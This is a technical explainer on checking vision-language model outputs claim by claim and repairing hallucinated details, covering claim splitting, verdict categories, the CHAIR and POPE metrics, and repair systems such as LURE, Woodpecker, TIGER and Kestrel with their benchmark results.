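# Checking a vision-language model's output claim by claim, and repairing it without adding new facts

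## What it means to check and repair an output claim by claim

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image, usually with a written instruction, and produces text about it, such as a caption, a longer description or an answer to a question. It usually consists of a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, a large language model that generates the text, and a network that aligns the two (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). Developers typically train the aligning network on image-caption pairs from the web, then tune the model on instructions paired with good responses (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*). The trained model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the instruction and the text generated so far.

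A vision-language model's output can read well and still be wrong about the image. A claim is one statement of fact that can be true or false on its own, and a hallucination is a claim in the output that the image contradicts or does not support. Claim-by-claim repair splits the model's first text, the draft, into claims, compares each with the image, and changes only the ones that fail this check.

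Checking and repairing individual claims is worth doing because errors tend to be local. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, give typical cases in which two trucks become three or an intact bridge becomes a collapsed one, while the rest of the description is fine. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, counted object mentions in 1,500 captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. They found that 4.12% were false in the first sentence and 17.92% from the fourth sentence on, so even late in a caption more than four in five of the objects counted were in the image. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark false passages in answers from five models, and the annotators rarely marked more than one per answer.

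Vision-language models describe absent objects partly because the language model has learned which things go together. Li and colleagues found that about half of the absent objects their models described were among the ten most common in COCO, the photo collection behind much of the training data. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a photo shows a wakeboarder but no boat, and the model still describes the tow rope as attached to a boat. When they had the model list short, separate facts instead of writing freely, it mentioned these associated but absent objects about 2.6 times less often.

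More recent models still make these mistakes. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 27.68% for GPT-5.2 and 32.19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Fuzzing tests are designed to provoke errors, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

### The three verdicts

Suppose a photo shows a man in a red shirt holding a coffee beside two trucks. The street is in full view, with nothing that could hide another truck or an animal. The model's draft is a single sentence that makes eight claims: "A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside three trucks, and a brown dog sleeps at his feet."

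| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A man is present | supported | visible |
| His shirt is red | supported | visible |
| He holds a coffee | supported | visible |
| He is beside trucks | supported | visible |
| There are three trucks | contradicted | there are two |
| A dog is present | contradicted | the whole street is in view, without a dog |
| The dog is brown | contradicted | no dog exists to be brown |
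| The dog is asleep at his feet | contradicted | no dog exists to be asleep |

Half the claims are wrong, so this draft is much worse than usual. The last two errors depend on the one before them, so removing the dog also removes them.

A claim is supported if the input shows it, contradicted if the input shows something incompatible with it, and unsupported if the input does neither. *FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) uses the same three categories for text fact-checking. Its annotators checked 185,445 claims against Wikipedia and labeled each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

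The hard cases are about absence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds*, offer a clean definition. Let $S$ be the available views and $\Omega(S)$ the set of all complete scenes $W$ that fit them. Then, with their labels swapped for the ones used here, a claim $q$ is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{supported} & \text{if } q \text{ holds in every } W \in \Omega(S)\\
\text{contradicted} & \text{if } q \text{ holds in no } W \in \Omega(S)\\
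\text{unsupported} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

With the whole street in view, no scene that fits the photo has a dog in it, so the photo contradicts "a dog is present". If there were a low wall behind the man, some scenes that fit the photo would have a dog behind the wall and others would not, so the claim would be unsupported. The photo would still contradict "a dog is asleep at his feet", because his feet would be visible. The same reasoning applies to counts. If a third truck could be hidden behind the other two, the photo would support "at least two trucks", but "exactly two" and "three" would both be unsupported.

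This is difficult for models. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary question-answer pairs got 39.46% of 5,000 such questions exactly right. The score rose to 64.34% when they added components and training for tracking which scenes each view rules out.

*Knowing When to Yield* (2026) sets a stricter working rule for software agents in a simulated, text-only household. An agent may conclude that an object is missing from a place only after inspecting the place and receiving a complete list of its contents. A photo comes with no such list, so the verifier (whatever issues the verdict) has to judge whether the view really covers the place in question. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) lists reasons it may not: something blocks the line of sight, the object is out of frame, the scene is too dark or too distant, or the property is not visual. The verdict also depends on how the claim is worded.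 If the photo shows no dog but one might be just outside the frame, "a dog is visible in the photo" is contradicted, while "the man has a dog with him" is merely unsupported.

How to treat an unsupported claim is a policy choice. *When Verification Fails* (2026) describes two options for scientific claims. A closed-world rule passes a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while an open-world rule passes it unless something contradicts it. The claim that there is a dog behind the wall, where the image doesn't show, would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Work on images mostly follows the closed-world rule. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) counted objects that can't be verified from the image as "extrinsic" hallucinations, and objects that are definitely absent as "intrinsic" ones. Mickus and colleagues also told their annotators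 to count unverifiable objects as hallucinations, but exempted expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", which they regard as desirable. Softening a claim can therefore be a legitimate repair. The drawback of the closed-world rule is that a verifier that perceives images poorly will reject true claims, and changing or deleting those claims is over-correction.

### One pass through the example

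The first step is to split the output into claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) gives a typical prompt for this. Each claim must express exactly one fact and stand on its own, with pronouns resolved, so "sleeps at his feet" becomes "the dog is asleep at the man's feet". The prompt also turns hedged statements into definite ones, so the verifier receives "there might be a dog" as "there is a dog" and can reject it.

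Next, the verifier gives each claim a verdict. The verifier can be an object detector, another model, or the model that wrote the draft. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), for instance, uses a single prompt to have a judge model list the claims in an answer and mark each as supported, not supported, or contradicted by the image.

The system then ranks the claims by a risk score, which estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and flags some from the top of the list for repair. Suppose it can flag only two. Flagging "three trucks" and "a dog is present" would address all four errors, because removing the dog also removes its colour and posture. Flagging "the dog is brown" and "the dog is asleep" would leave the dog and the three trucks in the output.

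The repair replaces "three" with "two", deletes the clause about the dog, and keeps everything that was right in the draft. The repaired caption is "A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside two trucks."

The re-check splits the new text into claims and judges each one, as was done with the draft. Even a sentence this short needs it, because "there are two trucks" is a claim the draft did not make, and it has not yet been compared with the photo. The claim is true here, but a model rewriting the same sentence could as easily have replaced the dog with a backpack, and rewriting can introduce new details in several other ways.

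### CHAIR and POPE

Two measures recur in nearly all the experiments. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, and has two forms:

$$
\text{CHAIR-i}=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad
\text{CHAIR-s}=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.
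$$

Later papers often count whole captions instead of sentences in CHAIR-s. Lower is better for both. The program looks only for the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined. It uses a synonym list to map "player" to "person", and has a rule that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test split contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model.

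Leaving the coffee aside, the example draft mentions a person, trucks and a dog, so its CHAIR-i is 1/3 and its CHAIR-s is 1. The repair brings both to 0, but correcting only the dog would have done the same, because CHAIR doesn't detect a wrong number of trucks or a blue shirt described as red. Caption length also affects the scores. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

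POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids the dependence on length by asking yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". Half of the questions concern objects that are in the image. The other half concern absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last setting, called "adversarial", is usually the hardest. Early models tended to answer yes to everything. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96.23% of the random questions, for an accuracy of 53.30%. When Han and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, it scored 87.20% on random questions and 83.47% on adversarial ones. POPE measures whether a model affirms an absent object when asked about it, not whether the model mentions the object unprompted.

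### From checking text to LURE

Checking and repairing a finished output began with work on text. FEVER provided the task of judging a claim against evidence. *RARR* (2022) added repair: it looked up sources for passages written by language models and edited the passages to agree with them, changing only 10–20% of the text and preserving its original intent over 90% of the time. *FActScore* (2023) evaluated each fact separately, because a long text contains many pieces of information, each of which can be true or false. In October 2023, two papers applied after-the-fact correction to the outputs of vision-language models. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues) presented LURE, and *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues) presented a five-stage chain of existing models that needs no training.

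Hallucinated objects tend to be ones that often occur together with other objects in the description, to have a low probability when the model generates them, and to come late in the text. Zhou and colleagues used these three regularities to build training data for LURE. They had GPT-3.5 insert plausible but absent objects into correct descriptions, and they replaced objects that were uncertain or near the end with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". They then trained a vision-language model, the revisor, to recover the correct description from the image and the altered text.

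In use, LURE puts the placeholder over any object in the draft for which

$$-\log p(\text{object}) \ge \gamma \quad\text{or}\quad \text{position} \ge \eta \times \text{length},$$

with $\gamma$ and $\eta$ as fixed thresholds. The revisor then replaces each placeholder with something that fits the image, or drops it. On LLaVA this took CHAIR-s from 54.0% to 27.1% and CHAIR-i from 11.3% to 6.4%. (The starting figures illustrate how local the errors are: over half of the captions had a false object in them, yet only about one object mention in nine was false.) Removing any one of the three regularities from the method made CHAIR-s worse in a test on MiniGPT-4.

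LURE only partly repairs output claim by claim, though. It replaces objects with placeholders based on their probability and position, without first comparing them with the image. In the example, it would probably replace "dog" because the word comes late, but not "three", because the rule covers only objects. The revisor also rewrites the whole description, so it can change words that nobody had reason to doubt.

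### Other ways to reduce hallucination

The simplest alternative is to score the whole response and reject it if the score is poor. This works as a filter, but it would discard the example draft's four correct claims, and the score would not show that the errors are in one number and one clause.

One can also generate several responses and keep the best, but the choice is limited to what the model produced, and each candidate may have its own small error. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Omni. They used CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to choose among the responses. CHAIR-i fell from 6.9% to 4.7%, but CHAIR-s rose from 7.0% to 8.0%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. With VisualPRM as the scorer, both measures fell.

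A third family of methods changes decoding, which is how the model picks each token. Visual contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy and favours tokens that depend on the real one. Results vary a good deal. In Han and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, this method raised CHAIR-s from 21.93% to 23.87%, while another decoding method, DeCo, lowered it to 16.20%. Many of these methods are based on the assumption that models hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, tested that assumption by steering models toward the image, and some of the models hallucinated more. They also found that several decoding methods made models repeat themselves, which can improve their CHAIR-i scores because every repeated mention of a real object enlarges the denominator.

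Han and colleagues' own method edits the finished text without changing the decoding. It measures how much more likely each sentence is given the image than given a blank input, and cuts the response off at the first sentence that falls below a threshold. CHAIR-s dropped to 10.87%, the lowest in their comparison. But the method only keeps or removes whole sentences, and it always keeps the first one to avoid returning an empty answer. The example draft is a single sentence, so it would be kept unchanged, including the third truck and the dog.

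Retraining tries to fix the problem in the model itself and adds no computation to each response. However, it requires large sets of preference data, and Wu and colleagues note that the retrained models sometimes do worse than the originals on general tasks. Training on more data doesn't always help either. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on the data they had built for their revisor, its CHAIR-s rose from 26.8% to 31.0%, whereas the separate revisor lowered it to 19.7%. Correcting the output afterwards leaves the model unchanged but adds computation to every response, which Wu and colleagues put at three to five sequential model calls.

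## Splitting a response into single claims

The practice of splitting model output into single facts and scoring each one goes back largely to *FActScore*, which measured how much of a model-written biography Wikipedia supports. The sentence turned out to be too large a unit. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Calling such a sentence false ignores the part that is right, and with a label like "partly supported" annotators may disagree about where it applies. *FActScore* therefore counts single claims, which it calls atomic facts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed the split and human annotators revised it. For a response $y$ with the list of facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

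$$
f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].
$$

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether $C$ supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the pieces of information in $C$ neither conflict nor overlap. The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the response. With the photo in place of Wikipedia, the example draft makes eight claims, four of them supported, and scores 50%. If the splitter left "a brown dog sleeps at his feet" in one piece, the same draft would make six claims, still with four supported, and score 67%. So error rates per claim are comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

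### Sentences and triples

A splitter can write claims as short sentences, as in *FActScore* and *IntroConformal*, or as subject-relation-object triples. TIGER, the repair system that Zhao and colleagues built, uses triples. This is the example draft in both forms:

| Sentence | Triple |
|---|---|
| There is a man. | (man, exists in, image) |
| The man is wearing a red shirt. | (man, wearing, red shirt) |
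| The man is holding a coffee. | (man, holding, coffee) |
| The man is beside trucks. | (man, beside, trucks) |
| There are three trucks. | (trucks, count, 3) |
| There is a dog. | (dog, exists in, image) |
| The dog is brown. | (dog, is, brown) |
| The dog is asleep at the man's feet. | (dog, sleeping at, man's feet) |

TIGER's prompt gives standard relations for common cases, such as "is" for attributes and "count" for numbers, and allows plain verbs for actions. The subject must be a bare noun, so (car, is, red) is correct but (red car, is, parked) is not, because its subject includes a separate claim about colour. TIGER extracts triples from the image in the same format, so it can compare them field by field with the response's triples when it scores the claims.

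The prompt has no such rule for the object. Its examples include (man, wearing, red shirt), which combines two facts. If the shirt were blue, the triple would be half right. Splitting it into (man, wearing, shirt) and (shirt, is, red) would avoid this.

Triples are easier than sentences for a program to compare and link. Three of the triples above have "dog" as their subject, so a program can link them to the same animal. But some short claims fit in a sentence and not in a triple. "The man hands the woman a coffee" has three participants, and a triple has room for only two.

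To find out how much triples leave out, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash split a sample of outputs into claims and label each claim by whether triples could express it. People then audited 20% of the results.

| Dataset | Claims | Triples can express | One triple is enough | Needs several linked triples | Temporal, or too many participants | Abstract, subjective or causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
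| COCO (photos) | 637 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 44.7% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| MMHal-Bench (questions about images) | 321 | 78.1% | 48.0% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 13.6% |
| Clotho (sound recordings) | 199 | 74.4% | 25.6% | 48.7% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

(The MMHal-Bench row adds up to 101%, which is more than rounding explains.)

The 86.7% for COCO somewhat overstates how well triples cover the claims, because over half of those claims need several linked triples, and a verifier that judges each triple separately isn't quite judging the original claim. The remaining 13% or so can pass through a triple-based check unexamined. Zhao and colleagues report that TIGER helped even where triples could express less than 80% of a caption's claims, with CHAIR-s falling from 9.1% to 6.1%. But there were only 33 such captions, so the improvement is about one caption.

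### What the rules in the prompts prevent

The rule of one fact per claim prevents a verifier from accepting a claim that is only partly right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that this error recurs in text fact-checking when the splitter leaves a statement with several parts whole and the verifier accepts all of it on evidence for only some of it. In the example, "the man is beside three trucks" might pass because he is beside trucks, even if the number is wrong.

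Prompts differ on what counts as one fact. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three claims. The prompt in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) keeps attributes together if the separate claims would contradict each other or lose meaning. That makes sense for a white and black dog, because "the dog is white" and "the dog is black" could both be judged false even though the description is right. But the prompt also keeps "the ball is large and round" together, although splitting it would cause neither problem.

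Replacing pronouns with the nouns they refer to prevents the verifier from checking the wrong thing. For example, "It is asleep at his feet" doesn't specify what is asleep. *CREDENCE* (2026), which works on text, uses a program to restore the name when a sentence about Albert Einstein yields a claim that begins with "He". But people in photos are rarely named. If there were two men in the example photo, "the man is holding a coffee" would be ambiguous. "The man in the red shirt is holding a coffee" would identify him, but it would also put a second fact into the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses the same conflict in text fact-checking, between isolating a fact and keeping the context that gives it meaning.

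The ban on added inference prevents invented claims. From the example draft, a language model might well produce "the dog belongs to the man". If the verifier rejected that claim, the repair step would have to correct something the draft never said. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, instruct their splitter not to add ages, locations, motivations, intentions or causes unless the text states them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) goes further by having the model copy claims word for word. A model that paraphrases may correct a mistake without flagging it, and the verifier would then approve a statement that isn't in the draft. However, strict copying is hard to combine with resolving pronouns, which changes the wording.

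Leaving out opinions prevents arbitrary verdicts. In two worked examples from *IntroConformal*, the claim that a scene of baseball players "captures the camaraderie and teamwork among the players" counts as non-factual, while the claim that a scene with a pizza has "a cozy and inviting atmosphere" counts as factual. *IntroConformal* prompts its splitter to omit such claims, but the claim lists in these two examples appear to come from an earlier benchmark that the paper reused.

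### What happens to hedges

*IntroConformal*'s prompt turns "possibly a dog" into "a dog" for good reason. Taken literally, "there is possibly a dog behind the wall" is right for nearly any photo with a wall, so a model that hedged everything would almost never be wrong.

But removing the hedge changes the claim. "Possibly $q$" is right if $q$ holds in at least one complete scene that fits the photo, while "$q$" is supported only if it holds in every such scene. The two differ exactly when the photo leaves $q$ undetermined, which is when a careful writer would hedge.

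Suppose one draft says "there may be a dog behind the wall" and another says "there is a dog behind the wall", and the photo doesn't show what is behind it. Once splitting removes the hedge, both drafts make the same claim, which is judged unsupported. The annotators in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* would have treated the two drafts differently, since their instructions exempted expressions of uncertainty.

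Removing hedges also causes problems for repair. If the draft says there may be a dog behind the wall, the editor receives "there is a dog behind the wall" as the claim to fix and could delete an appropriate hedge. Softening a claim also stops working as a repair. If the editor changes "there is a dog" to "there may be a dog", the re-check removes the hedge and flags the same unsupported claim again, so only deletion would pass.

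*IntroConformal* can make the opposite error, since it keeps the claims that pass instead of editing the draft. A hedged claim that the verifier accepts comes out as a plain assertion, more confident than what the model wrote.

TIGER's prompt has no rule about hedges, and its triples have no field for them, so (dog, exists in, image) could stand for both the hedged draft and the unhedged one. One remedy would be to store the hedge alongside the claim. The verifier could still judge the claim without its hedge, and the system would flag a hedged claim only if the image contradicted it.

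### Separating what is seen from what is inferred or known

A response can mix visual description with inference and outside knowledge. In *Evian*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate these three before judging any of them. They built the system to audit training data for vision-language models, but a draft response could be sorted the same way.

First, a language model marks up the response without changing its wording. It puts subjective judgements and inferences, such as "the room feels cozy", in INFER tags, and statements that depend on outside knowledge, such as "this is a Bauhaus-style lamp", in KNOW tags. It treats everything else as visual description. The model then rewrites the tagged passages as neutral description or deletes them, and smooths the result into a purely visual paragraph.

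A vision-language model scores each kind of content differently. It compares the visual version with the image, checks whether the inferences follow plausibly from what is visible, and compares the outside knowledge with its own knowledge. If the example draft ended with "so he must be on his break", an ordinary claim checker would mark that as unsupported, while Evian would score it on whether it is a reasonable conclusion from a man standing by trucks with a coffee.

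The line between inference and knowledge isn't always clear. In the prompt's examples, "The design suggests it is from the Victorian era" gets an INFER tag, although recognising Victorian design takes as much outside knowledge as recognising a Bauhaus lamp.

The rewriting step can also add something new. In one example from Jia and colleagues, "this is likely a wedding dress" becomes "a white dress". This is more cautious than just removing the hedge, which would give "this is a wedding dress". But the rewriting model receives only text, so "white" is a guess unless the response had already mentioned the colour.

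Evidence that the sorting helps is indirect. Jia and colleagues used Evian to select 10,000 training samples and fine-tuned a small model on them. The model averaged 70.20 across six benchmarks, compared with 67.93 when they left out the splitting stage.

### How splitting goes wrong

Language models that split a response into single claims seem to drop claims more often than they invent them. Vethiappan and colleagues had three models split 100 short statements about photos, and one author checked the results by hand. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, added nothing in 98 cases and covered every claim in 96. Llama-3.1-8B added nothing in 95 and covered every claim in 88.

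Splitting a longer text leaves more chances to miss something. In the pizza example from *IntroConformal*, the list of six claims omits the meat, fork, knife, two bowls and bottle mentioned in the caption. One of the six also combines a dining table, a white plate and a pizza.

The effect of dropping a claim during splitting depends on how the system produces its final answer. Suppose the dropped claim is that there is a bottle on the table. A system that returns only the accepted claims will omit the bottle, even if the claim was true. A system that edits the draft will leave the claim in the text unchecked, so any error in it remains.

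Gaps in the list of facts from the image matter less, at least for TIGER. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 30% of those facts at random and left the list of claims from the draft intact, CHAIR-s rose only from 5.0% to 5.4%, still below the 7.0% of the unrepaired captions. TIGER's repair step uses the image again, so it can recover some of what is missing.

Claims can also be too small to judge alone. "The man is pouring coffee into a cup" might become "the man is pouring coffee" and "there is a cup". Both would be true of a man pouring his coffee onto the ground next to a cup. To avoid this, Vethiappan and colleagues prompt for as few claims as possible, with the subject, verb and object or location kept together if they form one event. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covered that guarantees a split preserves a claim's truth.

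Finally, claims that depend on one another can get inconsistent verdicts. A verifier that sees the claims separately could reject "there is a dog" but accept "the dog is brown" because something brown is in view. Annotators for *FActScore* used a separate label, "irrelevant", for facts that depended on an earlier unsupported one or had nothing to do with the question. About 14% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies got this label, nearly all because they depended on an unsupported fact. Links between claims, like those in TIGER's graphs, at least record which claims the repair should edit together.

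### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

The evidence that splitting text into claims improves verification is mixed. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) summarises earlier studies of text, which found no consistent gain across different text lengths and verifiers. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tried to explain why in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026). They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators gave each claim a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether whole rumours were true or false. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

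| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Split, all the evidence repeated for each claim, correct verdicts on the claims | 0.587 |
| Split, matching evidence for each claim, correct verdicts | 0.627 |
| Split, matching evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Split, matching evidence, verdicts predicted by the same model | 0.596 |
| Split, all the evidence repeated, predicted verdicts | 0.434 |

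Splitting helped most when people had matched evidence to each claim and supplied the correct verdicts, which reveal much of the answer. In the last row, where the model had neither, splitting did considerably worse than leaving the rumour whole. The two rows with predicted verdicts come from a smaller test set, so the comparison is rough. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, Akhter and colleagues had no verdicts or matching evidence to supply, and splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, splitting made no significant difference. Showing a verifier the whole photo for every claim is similar to repeating all the evidence, while cropping the photo to the relevant region would be closer to matching evidence to each claim.

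Vethiappan and colleagues tested splitting on 17,901 pairs of a photo and a statement, each with a label equivalent to supported, contradicted or unsupported. The models judged each fact in a statement separately, and a fixed rule combined the verdicts. A statement counted as supported only if all its facts were, and as contradicted if any fact was. Compared with judging the statement whole, this corrected 468 errors but introduced 644 new ones, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Nearly two-thirds of the statements contained only one fact, so there was nothing to split. On statements with two or more facts, splitting did worse than judging the statement whole.

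Part of the loss comes from combining the verdicts. If a verifier is right about each fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts all four facts of a true statement only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). Repair avoids this because it acts on each verdict separately, so one wrong verdict leads to one wrong edit or one missed error.

The other part is lost context, which does affect repair. When the models saw all the facts together, as parts of one statement, the best accuracy was 75.7%, slightly above the 75.4% for whole statements. When a model split the statement and judged the parts itself in one response, accuracy was 76.5%. The methods also failed on different statements. A small classifier trained to weigh twelve predictions, some from whole statements and some from split ones, reached 80.3%.

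These results suggest showing the verifier the rest of the text along with each claim. But when that text is a model's draft, it may contain other hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues hide the draft while TIGER extracts facts from the image, because a model that has just read about a dog may be more likely to report one.

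## Checking claims with detectors and other outside tools

Object detectors and segmenters can check a claim without using the draft that made it, so the draft can't bias their results. A detector takes the photo and a noun such as "dog", and returns a box around each match with a confidence score. A segmenter does the same but returns a mask of the matching pixels instead of a box. Each tool can check only some kinds of claim, so a system has to route each claim to a suitable one. The last two claims in this table are additions to the example draft.

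| Claim | Tool | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog. | Detector or segmenter, searching for "dog" | No boxes |
| There are three trucks. | Detector or segmenter, searching for "truck" | Two boxes |
| The shirt is red. | Question-answering model, given a crop of the shirt and "What colour is the shirt?" | "Red" |
| The man is left of the trucks. | Arithmetic on the boxes for the man and the trucks | Which centre is further left |
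| The sign on the truck reads "Fresh Fish". | Text recognition | The words it reads and where they are |

If a detector searches for "brown dog" and finds nothing, the image could have no dog or a dog of another colour. Searching for "dog" and then asking about the colour distinguishes these cases.

### Woodpecker's five stages

Woodpecker, the 2023 system by Yin and colleagues, would handle the example draft like this:

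1. GPT-3.5 lists the main objects in the text: man, shirt, coffee, truck, dog.
2. For each object, a template asks whether there is one in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5 writes the other questions, such as "What color is the shirt?" and "Where is the dog?". Its prompt tells it to skip anything the draft hedged.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any object named in words, answers the questions about existence and number. BLIP-2, a question-answering model, answers the rest.
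4. Templates turn the detector's results into statements such as "There are 2 trucks" and "There is no dog". A small language model turns the other questions and answers into statements such as "The shirt is red".
5. GPT-3.5 receives the draft and these statements, and corrects the draft with as few changes as possible. It also adds the coordinates of each object's box, so that a reader can check the result.

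In the last step, GPT-3.5 receives only text, so it can't check statements against the photo. Its prompt also allows it to "enrich" the original sentence with the new information, so a mistaken detection can end up in the text.

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four parts of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions: existence, count, position and colour. Each image comes with two questions. The score for each part is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, for a maximum of 200. Woodpecker raised LLaVA's score from 95.00 to 160.00 on count and from 78.33 to 155.00 on colour, but only from 53.33 to 55.00 on position. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gain on position was small because BLIP-2 is weak at position and GPT-3.5 may not work out positions from box coordinates.

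The POPE results show how much the outcome depends on the detector. Recall here is the percentage of objects in the image that the model says are there. These are the results for randomly chosen absent objects, with 300 questions per model:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.00% | 87.67% | 84.00% | 78.67% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% | 85.33% | 34.67% | 77.33% |
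| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% | 86.33% | 94.67% | 78.00% |
| Otter | 72.33% | 86.67% | 91.33% | 78.67% |

The four models' results start far apart and end up nearly identical because the detector's answers have largely replaced their own. This greatly improves MiniGPT-4. LLaVA, which was already about as accurate as the detector, gains little, and its answers now wrongly rule out more objects that are present.

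*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the set of tools with UniHD. GPT-4V reads each claim and writes a query for every tool that could help. Besides Grounding DINO, the tools include MAERec, which reads text in images, and a web search for outside facts. GPT-4V itself answers questions about attributes, then judges each claim using all the evidence.

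Chen and colleagues compared UniHD with GPT-4V judging the same claims without tools, on 400 captions and answers. The tools raised the share of hallucinated claims GPT-4V caught from 79.98% to 85.29%, while the share of correct claims it wrongly flagged rose only slightly, from 21.65% to 22.26%. The tools helped most with text in images and outside facts, and very little with attributes, for which UniHD had no separate tool. Chen and colleagues also show UniHD failing when a tool supplied wrong evidence and GPT-4V accepted it, and when the evidence was right but GPT-4V did not change its original judgment.

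### Kestrel's rule for changing an answer

*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the model cite its evidence, and changes an answer only when that evidence seems strong. It uses *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a segmenter that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines everything that matches. One component of SAM 3 determines whether the object is present, separately from locating it.

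SAM 3 needs short, concrete phrases. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) tested it on conversational prompts involving things like function and physical safety. It scored 39.7% and 35.4% on two test sets for how well its outlines overlapped the correct ones. So a checker would first need to turn a claim about "something he could safely sit on" into a search for a chair or a bench.

Suppose the question is "Are there three trucks in the image?" and the model answers yes. Kestrel then goes through four steps.

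The model restates the question as the claim "there are three trucks" and gives it the type "count" and the search term "truck". For claims about existence, count or colour, the prompt doesn't allow words for colour, number or position in the search term.

**Collecting evidence.** SAM 3 returns masks for the trucks it finds with a confidence of at least 0.5. For existence claims, Kestrel can repeat the search with a threshold of 0.35. It saves the outlined image, the boxes, enlarged crops and a written statement of the result, here that there are two trucks. Each piece of evidence gets an identifier.

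**Judging the claim.** The vision-language model labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient". The last label corresponds to "unsupported" in this report. The model must rely only on the evidence, cite the identifiers and give its confidence as a number. The prompt tells it not to use common sense.

**Deciding whether to change the answer.** Kestrel can change the answer only if the verdict cites evidence and its stated confidence passes a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Otherwise Kestrel keeps the answer and collects more evidence in another round, with the earlier claims and verdicts available to the model. It runs at most three rounds and stops early if the answer is stable and the verdict is "supported" twice in a row.

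The confidence is a number the model writes down, so 0.90 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten such verdicts are right.

Kestrel raised accuracy across nine versions of POPE by an average of 3.31 points for Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, and 3.03 points for InternVL3.5. On the four hallucination parts of MME, Qwen3-VL's total rose by 28.34 points, from 731.66 to 760.00 out of 800. Count and position improved by 11.67 points each and existence by 5, while colour stayed the same. Each part has only 60 questions, and one more correct answer can add 5 points if it completes a pair, so the whole gain could come from as few as seven or so of the 240 questions.

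Mao and colleagues also ran Woodpecker's procedure on the newer models. It lowered InternVL3.5's MME total from 743.33 to 715.01, while Kestrel raised it to 763.34. Woodpecker's procedure helped weak models in 2023, but it can make a strong one worse.

Most of Kestrel's benefit seems to come from the evidence and not from its caution. This is how accuracy changed on the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photos when Mao and colleagues removed parts of the system:

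| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL alone | 87.37% |
| Kestrel without SAM 3 or the evidence in words | 87.58% |
| Kestrel with SAM 3's images but no evidence in words | 88.61% |
| Kestrel without the rule for changing answers | 89.30% |
| Full Kestrel | 89.45% |

Putting the evidence into words matters a good deal, perhaps because the model can read "two trucks" more easily than it can count outlines. The rule for changing answers adds only 0.15 points, or about 14 answers in 9,000.

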